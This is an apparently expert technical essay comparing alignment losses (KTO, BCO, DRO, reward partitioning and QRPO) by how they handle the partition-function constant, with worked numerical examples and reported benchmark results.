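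The full ULMA (unified language model alignment) method applies the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, to responses labeled yes and keeps the comparison with the reference policy only for responses labeled no. Cai and colleagues report that their methods outperformed DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback on three benchmarks and a new dataset, and that ULMA's gain grew with the quality of the positive examples. That isn't evidence about the constant, because the supervised loss contains neither a reference policy nor a $Z(x)$.

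### KTO

The best-known loss for yes/no labels is KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky optimization. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took its form from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gambles. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and each additional gain matters less to them than the one before. Write $\ell(x,y)$ for the log-ratio of a response and $z_0$ for the reference point. The value of a response is

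$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\ell(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if the response is desirable,}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \ell(x,y))\big) & \text{if it is undesirable,}\end{cases}$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big],$$

where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$, depending on the label. Training raises the log-ratios of desirable responses above $z_0$ and pushes those of undesirable ones below it.

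The reference point is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. For a single prompt, this would be an excellent substitute for the constant. Averaging the reward formula over the optimal policy's responses gives $\mathbb{E}[r] = \beta z_0 + \beta\log Z(x)$. Subtracting this from the formula for one response leaves

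$$\beta\,\ell(x,y) - \beta z_0 = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}[r],$$

and the constant cancels. KTO would then compare each response with the policy's average on the same prompt.

Computing that average requires fresh samples for every prompt, which Ethayarajh and colleagues considered too slow. They use a cheaper estimate. In a batch of $m$ prompts and responses, they pair each prompt with the response to the next prompt, and the last prompt with the first response. They then average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs:

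$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\right), \qquad y_{m+1} = y_1.$$

The estimate leaves out the matching responses because dataset builders often chose them for being clearly good or bad, which makes their log-ratios unusually large. The paper acknowledges that the estimate is biased. Training treats the estimate as a constant, without sending gradients through it.

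The estimate is also the same for the whole batch, so the cancellation above no longer holds for each prompt. In the pass-rate example, $\beta z_0$ should be 0.204 for the hard prompt and 0.030 for the easy one. If both get the average, 0.117, a pass on the easy prompt can never reach the reference point, because even a policy that always passes has an implicit reward of only $0.5\times\log(1/0.9) = 0.053$. KTO's gradient is strongest at the reference point and fades in both directions, so it stays large on a prompt with almost no room for improvement.

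Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that adding a different constant to each prompt's rewards leaves the optimal policy and every Bradley-Terry probability unchanged, but changes the values that KTO assigns if $z_0$ stays fixed. They suggest that this could help explain why human judges favored KTO over DPO more strongly than GPT-4 did. A prompt's difficulty can therefore also affect KTO's loss.

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct for unequal numbers of labels. With $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable responses, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping $\lambda_D n_D / (\lambda_U n_U)$ between 1 and 1.5. If there are ten undesirable responses for each desirable one and $\lambda_U = 1$, this puts $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. They suggest a ratio below 1 for tasks where avoiding bad responses matters more, such as preventing toxic output. The weights balance the dataset as a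 whole, so they can't balance a prompt that has only undesirable responses.

In their main comparison, DPO used preference pairs, and KTO used the same responses with each winner labeled desirable and each loser undesirable. They trained Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was about as good as DPO according to GPT-4. Without that step, KTO did significantly better on the 7- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models. On Mistral-7B, human judges preferred KTO's answers to the dataset's own answers 72.9% of the time, against 62.1% for DPO, with 214 comparisons each.

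A second set of runs changed parts of the loss. Each run started from the same 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and made one pass through UltraFeedback. The scores are percentages on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) and chat (AlpacaEval 2):

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 |
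| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 11.6 |
| KTO, $z_0$ fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO, $-\log\sigma$ in place of $1-\sigma$ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |

Estimating the reference point $z_0$, rather than setting it to zero, raised KTO's scores by about four points on each of the reasoning benchmarks and almost nothing on chat. KTO still scored well above DPO with $z_0$ at zero, so most of its lead in this experiment came from other parts of the method. On TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, KTO scored 31.2, below both DPO (36.5) and the starting model (36.3).

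Later comparisons have been less favorable to KTO. DRO, which learns a constant for each prompt, outperformed KTO in tests by DRO's developers. KTO also did worse than DPO in most of the experiments in the paper that introduced BCO, the method most similar to KTO.

### BCO

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) treats the policy as a classifier that predicts whether a response will get a thumbs-up. The classifier's score is the implicit reward $s$ minus a shift $\delta$. The binary classifier optimization (BCO) loss is $-\log\sigma(s-\delta)$ for a thumbs-up and $-\log\sigma(\delta - s)$ for a thumbs-down.

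They justify this loss by relating it to DPO. For any two numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b}) = 1 + e^{-a} + e^{-b} + e^{-(a+b)} > 1 + e^{-(a+b)}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $-\log\sigma(a) - \log\sigma(b) > -\log\sigma(a+b)$. Let $a = s_w - \delta$ and $b = \delta - s_l$. The shift $\delta$ cancels in the sum, so the right-hand side becomes the DPO loss for the pair. The two classifier terms therefore always sum to more than the DPO loss, and reducing their sum lowers an upper bound on that loss.

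The gap between the two sides of the bound depends on $e^{-a} + e^{-b}$, which is smallest when $\delta$ is halfway between $s_w$ and $s_l$. For unpaired data, Jung and colleagues set $\delta$ to a moving average of the midpoint between the average implicit rewards of thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. In the strawberry example, after all log-probabilities have dropped by 10, the implicit rewards are -0.7 and -1.2 and the DPO loss is still 0.474. The classifier loss is 1.366 with $\delta = 0$ and 1.152 with $\delta = -0.95$, so the shift tightens the bound but leaves it loose.

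Unlike $\hat z_0$ in KTO, $\delta$ can be negative, which Jung and colleagues argue is essential. For responses drawn from the reference policy, the average implicit reward is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which starts at zero and has to fall as the policy changes. In their view, a reference point that can't go below zero keeps the policy too close to where it started.

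The argument is sound, but an unrestricted shift lets BCO allow a uniform drop across the whole dataset, much as DPO allows one within each pair. If every implicit reward falls by the same amount, the midpoint falls with them and the BCO loss returns to its old value. With KTO's floor at zero, the same drop changes the loss slightly. If $\beta = 0.1$ and $z_0 = 1$, the loss on the two strawberry answers rises from 0.876 to 0.904 when both log-probabilities drop by 10.

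The two methods also differ in how they treat a desirable response to which the policy assigns a very low probability. At an implicit reward of -3, with the reference points at zero, the weight on the gradient is 0.95 in BCO and 0.05 in KTO. Jung and colleagues see the small weight as a flaw because the policy barely learns from such responses under KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues see it as protection against wrong labels, though they concede that KTO may also ignore hard but necessary examples.

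The experiments don't settle this. Replacing $1-\sigma$ with $-\log\sigma$ gives KTO a loss much like BCO's, and in the table above that change erased most of KTO's advantage. Jung and colleagues found the opposite ordering, with BCO performing about as well as DPO, while KTO beat supervised fine-tuning but generally fell short of DPO. The classifier loss without the shift also trailed DPO. They trained four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on Capybara, another preference dataset, with three random seeds each and GPT-4o as judge. The logarithmic loss may depend more on a well-placed reference point, which would explain both papers' results, but their models and benchmarks also differ.

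Jung and colleagues also tested BCO on the 0-to-4 helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2. They counted a 4 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down, while DPO learned from the higher-rated response in each pair. BCO outperformed DPO on all four models, and KTO did so only on the smaller ones. BCO and DPO received different information, however. If a pair had ratings of 2 and 1, BCO trained against both responses, while DPO favored the one rated 2.

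### When prompts can share a reference point

A shared reference point does little harm when the prompts are about equally difficult. With 0/1 rewards and $\beta = 0.5$, the constants for pass rates of 45% and 55% are 0.677 and 0.754, and their midpoint is off by only 0.04 for each. For pass rates of 10% and 90%, the error is 0.35.

It is also fairly safe when each prompt comes with both a desirable and an undesirable response. A misplaced reference point then changes the size of the update on each response, but the gap between them still widens in the right direction. Preference pairs split into single labels always provide both responses, so most of the comparisons above were an easy test for KTO and BCO. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested unbalanced data by discarding 90% of the desirable responses, and KTO still outperformed DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. But they discarded responses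 at random, so the undesirable labels were not concentrated on the hard prompts.

In a deployed product, most prompts have only one rated response, and users give more thumbs-downs on tasks the model does badly, so a thumbs-down partly reflects the prompt as well as the response. The link to DPO also no longer holds, because it requires winning and losing responses to the same prompts.

An earlier version of the BCO paper addressed this problem directly. Jung and colleagues took responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo in UltraFeedback and counted a helpfulness rating of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. Thumbs-ups were much rarer on question answering and on FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks, than on chat prompts. To compensate, they weighted each thumbs-down by

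$$\frac{P(\text{thumbs-up}\mid x)}{P(\text{thumbs-down}\mid x)},$$

which they estimated with simple classifiers that read only the prompt. In the pass-rate example, a failure on the hard prompt would get a weight of $0.1/0.9 = 0.11$ and a failure on the easy prompt a weight of 9. Passes and fails then have equal total weight on each prompt.

On StableLM-2, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, the plain classifier loss produced answers that beat those of GPT-3.5 Turbo 12.2% of the time. Adding the shift raised this to 13.8%, adding the weights instead raised it to 14.8%, and adding both raised it to 16.2%. In another experiment, the training data paired FLAN prompts mostly with rejected responses. KTO and the unweighted version of BCO then did worse on those tasks than the model had done before preference training, while the weighted version did better. The gains on the small model are modest,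 but the FLAN result shows that a shared reference point can make a model worse at some tasks.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues address a similar confusion in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*. They use one person's data as positive examples and other people's data as negative ones. On its own, this would also penalize whatever all users have in common, so their loss corrects for that overlap.

The 2025 version of BCO consists of only the classifier and the shift. The weights in the earlier version didn't require a value for $Z(x)$, but they did require an estimate of how often responses to each prompt earn a thumbs-up. If the rewards are 0 and 1 and the responses come from the reference policy, a developer can calculate $Z(x)$ from that rate and beta alone.

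## Learning, estimating or fixing the constant

With 0/1 rewards, a developer can calculate $Z(x)$ from a prompt's pass rate. Ratings and reward-model scores take many values, which makes $Z(x)$ harder to find. Researchers have tried training a second network to predict it, estimating it from the scores of several responses, and replacing the reward with one for which $Z(x)$ is known and the same on every prompt.

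### Training a second network to predict the constant

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, proposed direct reward optimisation (DRO) for data in which each record holds a prompt, one response and one score. A value network $V(x)$ reads only the prompt, and its output takes the place of $\beta\log Z(x)$ in the regression loss:

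$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}} = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\left(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $\mu$ is the source of the training responses, such as an older model. Gradient descent adjusts the policy and the value network at the same time.

For a fixed policy, the best $V(x)$ is the average, over the training responses, of the reward minus the implicit reward. In the pass-rate example, the reference policy passes the hard prompt 10% of the time and $\beta = 0.5$. If the training responses come from the reference policy, the best value starts at the average reward, 0.1, because all implicit rewards start at zero. The targets are then 0.9 for a pass and -0.1 for a fail. As the policy moves toward passes, the best value rises until it reaches the correct constant, 0.247.

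Richemond and colleagues prove that the optimal policy and the true constant together minimise the loss. This minimum is unique if $\mu$ and the reference policy have the same support, meaning that each can produce every response the other can. As with REBEL's $c(x)$, the reason is that if the error is zero for every possible response, the probabilities can sum to one only if $V(x)$ equals $\beta\log Z(x)$.

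A real dataset never covers every possible response. If it has only one response for a prompt, the loss for that prompt is also zero when $V(x)$ equals the response's score and the policy hasn't changed. A value network that memorized the score for every prompt would leave the policy with nothing to learn. DRO therefore depends on the network not memorizing the scores. The network has to estimate how well responses usually score from the prompt's text and from training on similar prompts.

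Mistakes in $V(x)$ matter more here than mistakes in a baseline do in online reinforcement learning. If the policy generates the training responses, adding the same amount to all their scores has no effect on average, because pushing up every response in proportion to its probability cancels out. A fixed dataset contains responses in other proportions, so the pushes don't cancel. A value that is too low pushes up every response in the dataset, and one that is too high pushes them all down. On the hard prompt, setting the constant to zero led to a pass rate of 29.5% instead of 45.1%. If the policy had generated fresh responses throughout training, the same wrong constant would still have led to 45.1%.

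Richemond and colleagues put a limit on the damage. Let $\pi_V$ be the policy that minimises the loss when $V$ stays fixed, and let $V^{\pi_V}$ be the best value function for that policy. Then for every response,

$$\left|\log\frac{\pi_V(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right| \le \frac{2}{\beta}\,\max_{y}\left|\big(V^{\pi_V}(x) - V(x)\big)\left(1 - \frac{\pi_V(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right)\right|.$$

The right-hand side multiplies the error in the value by the mismatch between the policy and the data source, then divides by $\beta$. It is zero if either the error or the mismatch is zero. The same error in $V(x)$ can do ten times as much harm at $\beta = 0.1$ as at $\beta = 1$.

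Experiments on UltraFeedback compared DRO with KTO using two T5 models, older Google models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The scores were rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the dataset. PaLM 2, as judge, preferred DRO's answers to KTO's 63.4% of the time with the smaller model and 57.5% of the time with the larger one.

KTO only accepts yes/no labels, so Richemond and colleagues labeled a response desirable if its score was above the average for its batch. This discards the size of the scores, and it also labels a good answer to a hard prompt as undesirable if other prompts in the batch are easier. The comparison between DRO and KTO therefore measures the combined benefit of numerical scores and a learned constant. Unequal tuning is a smaller concern. They searched three values of beta for KTO and used a default of 1.0 for DRO, but a later check showed that 1.0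 was also the best of the three for DRO.

A second experiment says more about the constant itself. It varied whether the value came from a separate network or shared the policy's, and whether all prompts in a batch shared one value. The figures are win rates against the starting model for the 770-million-parameter T5, after a shortened run:

| | One value per batch | Several values per batch |
|---|---|---|
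| Separate value network | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| Network shared with the policy | 57.6% | 55.5% |

With separate networks, letting the value vary within a batch improved results by 4.5 points, which is fairly direct evidence that a shared constant, like the one in KTO, hurts performance. Using separate networks made a much larger difference, but it takes extra memory and computation. The value network was easy to tune, as changing its learning rate by a factor of 50 moved the win rate only between 76.8% and 79.1%.

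UltraFeedback has several scored responses for most prompts, so the value network had more data per prompt than it would have in a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Richemond and colleagues proposed DRO for such logs but didn't test it on any.

### Estimating the constant from scores

Since $Z(x)$ is an average over the reference policy's responses, the obvious alternative is to sample $n$ of them, score each one and compute

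$$\beta\log\hat Z(x) = \beta\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{r(x,y_j)/\beta}\right).$$

This requires no second network, but the exponential makes the estimate unreliable when beta is small. Matrenok and colleagues worked out how unreliable for rewards that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. When $n$ is large, the typical error in $\log\hat Z(x)$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{e^{\sigma^2/\beta^2}-1}{n}}.$$

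For $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, reducing this error to 1 takes about $e^{100}$ samples for each prompt, or roughly $10^{43}$ (the paper gives $10^{40}$). Either number is too large to be practical.

The number is so large because $e^{10r}$ grows much faster than high rewards become rare. Responses that score about ten standard deviations above the mean contribute most of the average, but the reference policy writes one only about once in $10^{23}$ attempts. Any sample of realistic size misses them, so the estimate is noisy and almost always too low. In this example the true constant is 5, but ten samples typically give an estimate of about 1.3.

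Sampling can still work, depending on the ratio of $\sigma$ to $\beta$. If the two are equal, ten samples give an error in $\log\hat Z(x)$ of about 0.4. The DRO experiments, with a variance of 1 and a beta of 1.0, were roughly in this easy region. Sampling is also safer when rewards have an upper limit than when they are normally distributed, because there is no distant tail to miss.

Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, estimate the constant from responses that are already in the dataset. Their method, reward partitioning optimization, needs no new samples. For each prompt it adds up

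$$\hat Z(x) = \sum_{j} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y_j)/\beta}$$

over the observed responses to that prompt, and then fits the policy by regression as before.

This sum includes only a handful of responses, while the definition of $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. It isn't a sample average either, because it weights each term by the response's reference probability instead of $1/n$. The regression's target probability for each observed response is then $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/\hat Z$. These targets sum to one, which leaves no probability for responses outside the dataset.

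In the strawberry example, the reference policy's log-probabilities were -6 for the short wrong answer and -45 for the correct one. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward of 1 raises the correct answer's -45 only to -35, so the wrong answer still has a target probability of almost 100%. If a prompt has only one response, the reward drops out of the formula. The target probability is then 1 whether the rating is a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, so the policy learns to imitate both. A sample average does no harm in that case, because one response gives $\beta\log\hat Z(x) = r(x,y)$ and a target log-ratio of zero, which leaves the policy where it is.

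Despite this, Faye and colleagues report large gains. They trained three Flan-T5 models, with 77 million to 2.85 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback with standardized scores and a beta of 1.0. A Mistral judge preferred their method to DRO 83% to 85% of the time, and a Llama judge did so 65% to 75% of the time. But their method beat the starting models almost as often (83% to 84% and 64% to 73%), so DRO seems to have improved very little on them in these runs. Richemond and colleagues, in contrast, found that DRO beat the starting model about 80% of the time. The most likely explanation is that Faye and colleagues' DRO baseline was badly tuned, so I would not read much into the comparison.

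Lowering $\beta$ from 1.0 to 0.1 made the results less predictable. The 783-million-parameter model's win rate over its starting point fell from 84.2% to 59.5% according to the Mistral judge, and the spread between runs grew from 1.6 points to 19.6. The smallest and largest models did better at the lower value, by 2 to 15 points depending on the model and the judge. Faye and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate depends on the dataset containing good and varied responses for each prompt, and suggest that a learned approximation of the constant might help when the dataset lacks these.

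### Choosing a reward with a known constant

Matrenok and colleagues noticed that $Z(x)$ depends only on how the rewards of the reference policy's responses are distributed. If a developer chooses a reward with a known distribution, the constant follows from a formula. QRPO does this with the quantile reward, which is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than the given one:

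$$r_q(x,y) = \Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y') \le r(x,y)\big].$$

A response with a quantile reward of 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt.

When ties are negligible, the quantile rewards of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. By definition, 30% of its responses lie in the bottom 30%, and the same is true of any other percentage. This holds for every prompt and every scorer. The average in $Z(x)$ then becomes a simple integral:

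$$Z_q = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right).$$

The prompt no longer appears in the formula. For small beta, the constant $\beta\log Z_q$ is very close to $1+\beta\log\beta$, and with $s$ for the implicit reward, the loss for one response is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}} = \big(r_q(x,y) - \beta\log Z_q - s\big)^2.$$

To use it, a developer samples $n$ responses to each prompt from the reference policy once, before training starts, and scores them with the same program or reward model that scores the training data. The quantile reward of a training response is the fraction of the $n$ scores that are no higher than its own. The training responses can come from any source, including the $n$ samples.

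The constant acts as a threshold. At the start of training every log-ratio is zero, so the loss raises the probability of a response only if its quantile reward is higher than the constant:

| Beta | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.770 | 0.954 | 0.993 |
| Share of reference responses that rise | 23% | 5% | 1% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, only responses above the 77th percentile become more likely. A response at the 90th percentile has a target of $0.9 - 0.77 = 0.13$, so its log-ratio should reach 1.3 and its probability should grow by a factor of 3.7. A response at the median should fall to 7% of its reference probability. The factor can't exceed about $1/\beta$, so even the best possible response becomes only about ten times as likely. Matrenok and colleagues compare the optimal policy to sampling $1/\beta + 1$ responses, here 11, and keeping the best.

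The threshold also explains why likelihoods fell during training on a preference dataset. The preferred responses had an average quantile reward of about 0.91 and the rejected ones about 0.45. The preferred average is above the threshold at $\beta = 0.1$, where the preferred responses became more likely, and below it at $\beta = 0.01$, where they became less likely. When all the training responses come from the reference policy, most of them *should* lose probability.

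### What the quantile costs

Matrenok and colleagues call the quantile reward an absolute signal. Each term of the loss needs only one response, but the reward in that term is computed by comparing the response with the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. Scoring the reference responses with a program or a reward model takes some computation. For an old human rating, the developer would have to find people to rate those responses on the same scale.

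The quantile also discards the distances between scores. If ten reference responses score between 0.80 and 0.81, the best of them still gets a quantile reward of 1 and the worst gets 0.1, even though the differences may be nothing but noise in the scorer. And because every prompt has the same spread of quantile rewards, the overall level of the scores disappears too. A developer can partly undo this by applying a further function $f$ to the quantile, for example one that turns the even spread into a bell curve. The constant remains computable from

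$$\tilde Z = \int_0^1 e^{f(t)/\beta}\,dt.$$

Matrenok and colleagues tried the logarithm of the quantile, which has the simple constant $\tilde Z = \beta/(\beta+1)$ and corresponds exactly to keeping the best of several samples. It did slightly worse than the plain quantile in preliminary runs. They prove that for small enough $\beta$, a broad family of increasing functions leads to nearly the same optimal policy once $\beta$ is rescaled. The logarithm isn't in that family because it has no lower limit.

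The quantile is still noisy because it is estimated from a sample. For a true quantile $q$, the standard deviation of the estimate is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$, or about 0.095 for $q = 0.9$ and ten samples, which isn't small compared with a target of 0.13. A response at the 90th percentile has a 7% chance of landing below the threshold and being pushed down by mistake. But the estimate is correct on average, and a squared-error fit learns the average target, so these mistakes tend to average out over many prompts. The estimate of $\log Z(x)$ for the original reward was low nearly every time, and averaging over prompts can't correct that.

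Quantiles also become less informative as the policy improves, because almost all its outputs eventually score above the reference samples. Matrenok and colleagues recommend training in rounds, each using the latest policy as its reference. They show that $N$ rounds at $\beta$ have the same optimum as a single round at $\beta/N$, and argue that the rounds are more stable. However, the proof assumes that the reward stays the same across rounds, while the quantile reward changes whenever the reference policy does.

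### How QRPO performed

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods: QRPO, DPO, REBEL and SimPO. For chat, they started from a Llama 8B model and a Mistral 7B model. They trained on UltraFeedback and on Magpie-Air, a dataset of 98,000 prompts with responses from a stronger Llama model, and scored responses with ArmoRM. For each method, they tried nine combinations of learning rate and beta in six data settings. The settings differed in whether the responses came from the dataset or the starting model, how the responses were paired, and whether the model first imitated the preferred answers. They chose the best model on validation data and tested it on separate prompts, which is a more careful protocol than most papers in this area follow.

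These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length:

| | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 |

QRPO's advantage in chat came mostly from Llama, with which it led clearly on UltraFeedback and narrowly on Magpie-Air. With Mistral, it led by less than half a point on one dataset and tied with DPO and SimPO on the other. Without the correction for length, it fell behind on Mistral, scoring 46.6 against SimPO's 49.9 on Magpie-Air and 36.7 against DPO's 39.0 on UltraFeedback, although these figures have standard errors of nearly two points. DPO or SimPO also had slightly higher ArmoRM scores than QRPO on Mistral.

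The programming results fit the argument for pointwise training better. The training set had 2,641 LeetCode problems, typically with about 100 tests each. The starting model passed 20.9% of the tests on average. QRPO raised this to 32.7%, DPO to 30.2%, REBEL to 26.1% and SimPO to 22.3%, while imitating correct solutions lowered it to 18.8%. I think QRPO's 2.5-point lead over DPO is encouraging but not conclusive, because the spread between seeds was 1.0 for QRPO and 1.4 for DPO, and the test set had only about 110 problems.

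When the training responses came from the reference policy, the test reward rose steadily with the number of reference samples. When they came from a stronger model, one to three samples were almost as good as many, because strong responses beat nearly all the reference samples. Training on the reference policy's responses gave better results than training on the stronger model's at $\beta = 0.1$, but the stronger model's responses gave the best results overall, at $\beta = 0.003$.

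For the benchmark runs, Matrenok and colleagues used 20 reference samples per LeetCode problem, three per UltraFeedback prompt and one per Magpie-Air prompt. With one sample, the quantile reward is 1 if the response does at least as well as that sample and 0 otherwise. The Magpie-Air models therefore learned from binary rewards, so their results can't be evidence that fine-grained scores help.

Their best chat results use a beta of 0.0003, and at that value the exact targets also matter little. With a single sample, a losing response has a target log-ratio of about -3,300, and one pass through the data is unlikely to move it anywhere near that far. The constant still determines which responses become more likely and which become less likely, but the policy never gets near the optimum in the derivation. They consider such a low beta unsuitable for training on many tasks at once and expect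 developers to use values around 0.1.

Matrenok and colleagues didn't directly compare the different ways to handle the constant. They left out DRO because it trains a second network and has no public code, and KTO because an earlier study found it weaker than DPO and SimPO. They also didn't compare QRPO with online reinforcement learning.

*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open Swiss language model, describes a large training run whose alignment stage used a length-normalized version of QRPO. This stage used ten reference responses per prompt, both as training data and to estimate the quantiles. Reusing the samples introduces a small bias, because each response is included in the count of responses that score no higher than it does. At $\beta = 0.1$, three of the ten responses (30%) exceed the threshold instead of 23%.

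The next version of the model went back to comparisons for this stage. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the developers first ran reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, then DPO on responses that the policy generated during training and a judge model scored. The switch is weak evidence against QRPO because the developers moved to online training at the same time, which made a large difference in their own tests. Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model, offline DPO left the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, at about 80, while online DPO raised it to 86.1.

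### Quantile rewards for pass/fail checks

The formula for $Z_q$ assumes that ties are rare, but with a pass/fail check nearly every response ties with many others. Such checks are common. In the reinforcement-learning stage of *Apertus 1.5*, for example, a program earned a reward only if it passed every test.

Suppose the reference policy passes with probability $p$. All of its responses score no higher than a pass, so a pass has a quantile reward of 1. Only its failing responses, a fraction $1-p$, score no higher than a fail, so a fail has a quantile reward of $1-p$. The gap between them is $p$. On a prompt with a 10% pass rate, a fail gets 0.9 and a pass gets 1, so the original gap of 1 shrinks to 0.1.

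Putting these two values into the formula for the optimal policy gives a pass rate of

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,e^{-p/\beta}}.$$

With the original 0/1 reward, the exponent is $-1/\beta$ instead of $-p/\beta$. The difference is large on hard prompts, as these optimal pass rates for $\beta = 0.1$ show:

| Reference policy passes | 1% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile reward of a fail | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
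| Optimal pass rate, quantile reward | 1.1% | 23% | 90% | 99.3% |
| Optimal pass rate, 0/1 reward | 99.6% | 99.96% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A policy that passes 10% of the time should learn to pass 23% of the time, while one that passes 1% of the time should hardly change. The quantile reward therefore weakens the signal most on problems where correct answers are rarest. A developer could lower beta to compensate, but the same beta applies to prompts where the signal is already strong.

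Using the standard constant by mistake would be worse. At a 10% pass rate and $\beta = 0.1$, the correct constant is 0.916 and the standard one is 0.770. A failed answer's quantile reward is 0.9, which is below the correct constant but above the standard one. With the standard constant, training would therefore push failed answers toward 3.7 times their previous probability, and passes toward ten times theirs. The target probabilities would add up to 431%.

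Matrenok and colleagues do give a version of QRPO for rewards with fewer than about ten possible values. The developer samples responses from the reference policy, counts how often each value $r_i$ occurs, and computes

$$\hat Z_q(x) = \sum_i \hat P(r_i\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{r_j\le r_i}\hat P(r_j\mid x)\right),$$

where $\hat P(r_i\mid x)$ is the observed share of responses with that value. This makes the constant correct again, but it now varies by prompt and depends on a sample, which is what the quantile was meant to avoid. It doesn't widen the gap between a pass and a fail. Matrenok and colleagues didn't test this version, and they leave open how its noise compares with that of estimating $Z(x)$ for the original reward.

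They avoided the problem on LeetCode by rewarding the share of tests passed, partly because their theory treats the reward as continuous. Some test cases also check behavior that the task description never specifies, so an all-or-nothing score would have given zero to programs that passed 99% of the tests. Shares of tests passed can still cluster at 0, where programs crash or don't run, and at 1. If 60% of the reference policy's programs fail every test, each of those programs gets a quantile reward of 0.6.

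For a true pass/fail check, it seems simpler to keep the 0/1 reward and estimate the pass rate $p$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the constant is roughly $1 + 0.1\log p$, which changes slowly with $p$: one pass in ten samples gives 0.77 and two give 0.84. The exception is when none of the ten samples pass, which happens 35% of the time if the true rate is 10%. The estimated constant is then 0. This does no harm if the developer trains only on those ten failed responses, since each has a target of zero. But if the dataset also includes a correct solution from elsewhere, training would push the model to make that solution about 22,000 times as likely. Adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary fail to every count, a standard correction for small samples, raises the constant in that case to 0.75.

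## Turning checks, reward models and ratings into usable scores

The regression loss needs a number for each response, and how to treat the constant depends on where that number comes from. A passed test means the same thing on every prompt, but a reward-model score of 2 may belong to an excellent answer on one prompt and a poor answer on another. Each source also has its own kinds of errors, and developers can correct some of them before training.

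### Verifiable checks

A verifiable reward comes from a program. For a mathematics problem, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with a stored one. For code, it runs unit tests. For an instruction such as "use no commas", it searches the response for commas. According to *PaTaRM*, the instruction-following test IFEval contains 541 prompts with 25 types of constraints that a program can check.

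A single check gives a score of 0 or 1, and several checks give the share passed, between 0 and 1. The score is already on a fixed scale and is usually the same each time the program runs. The developer mainly has to decide how to combine several checks on one response.

Suppose one program passes 99 of 100 unit tests and another passes all of them. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the gap between them is 0.01. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy raises the odds of the correct program over the nearly correct one by a factor of only $e^{0.1} = 1.11$, relative to the reference policy. An all-or-nothing reward makes that factor $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, but then the nearly correct program scores no better than one that crashes. Averaging the two rewards is a simple compromise. The correct, nearly correct and crashing programs then score 1, 0.495 and 0, and each step up multiplies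 the odds by about 150.

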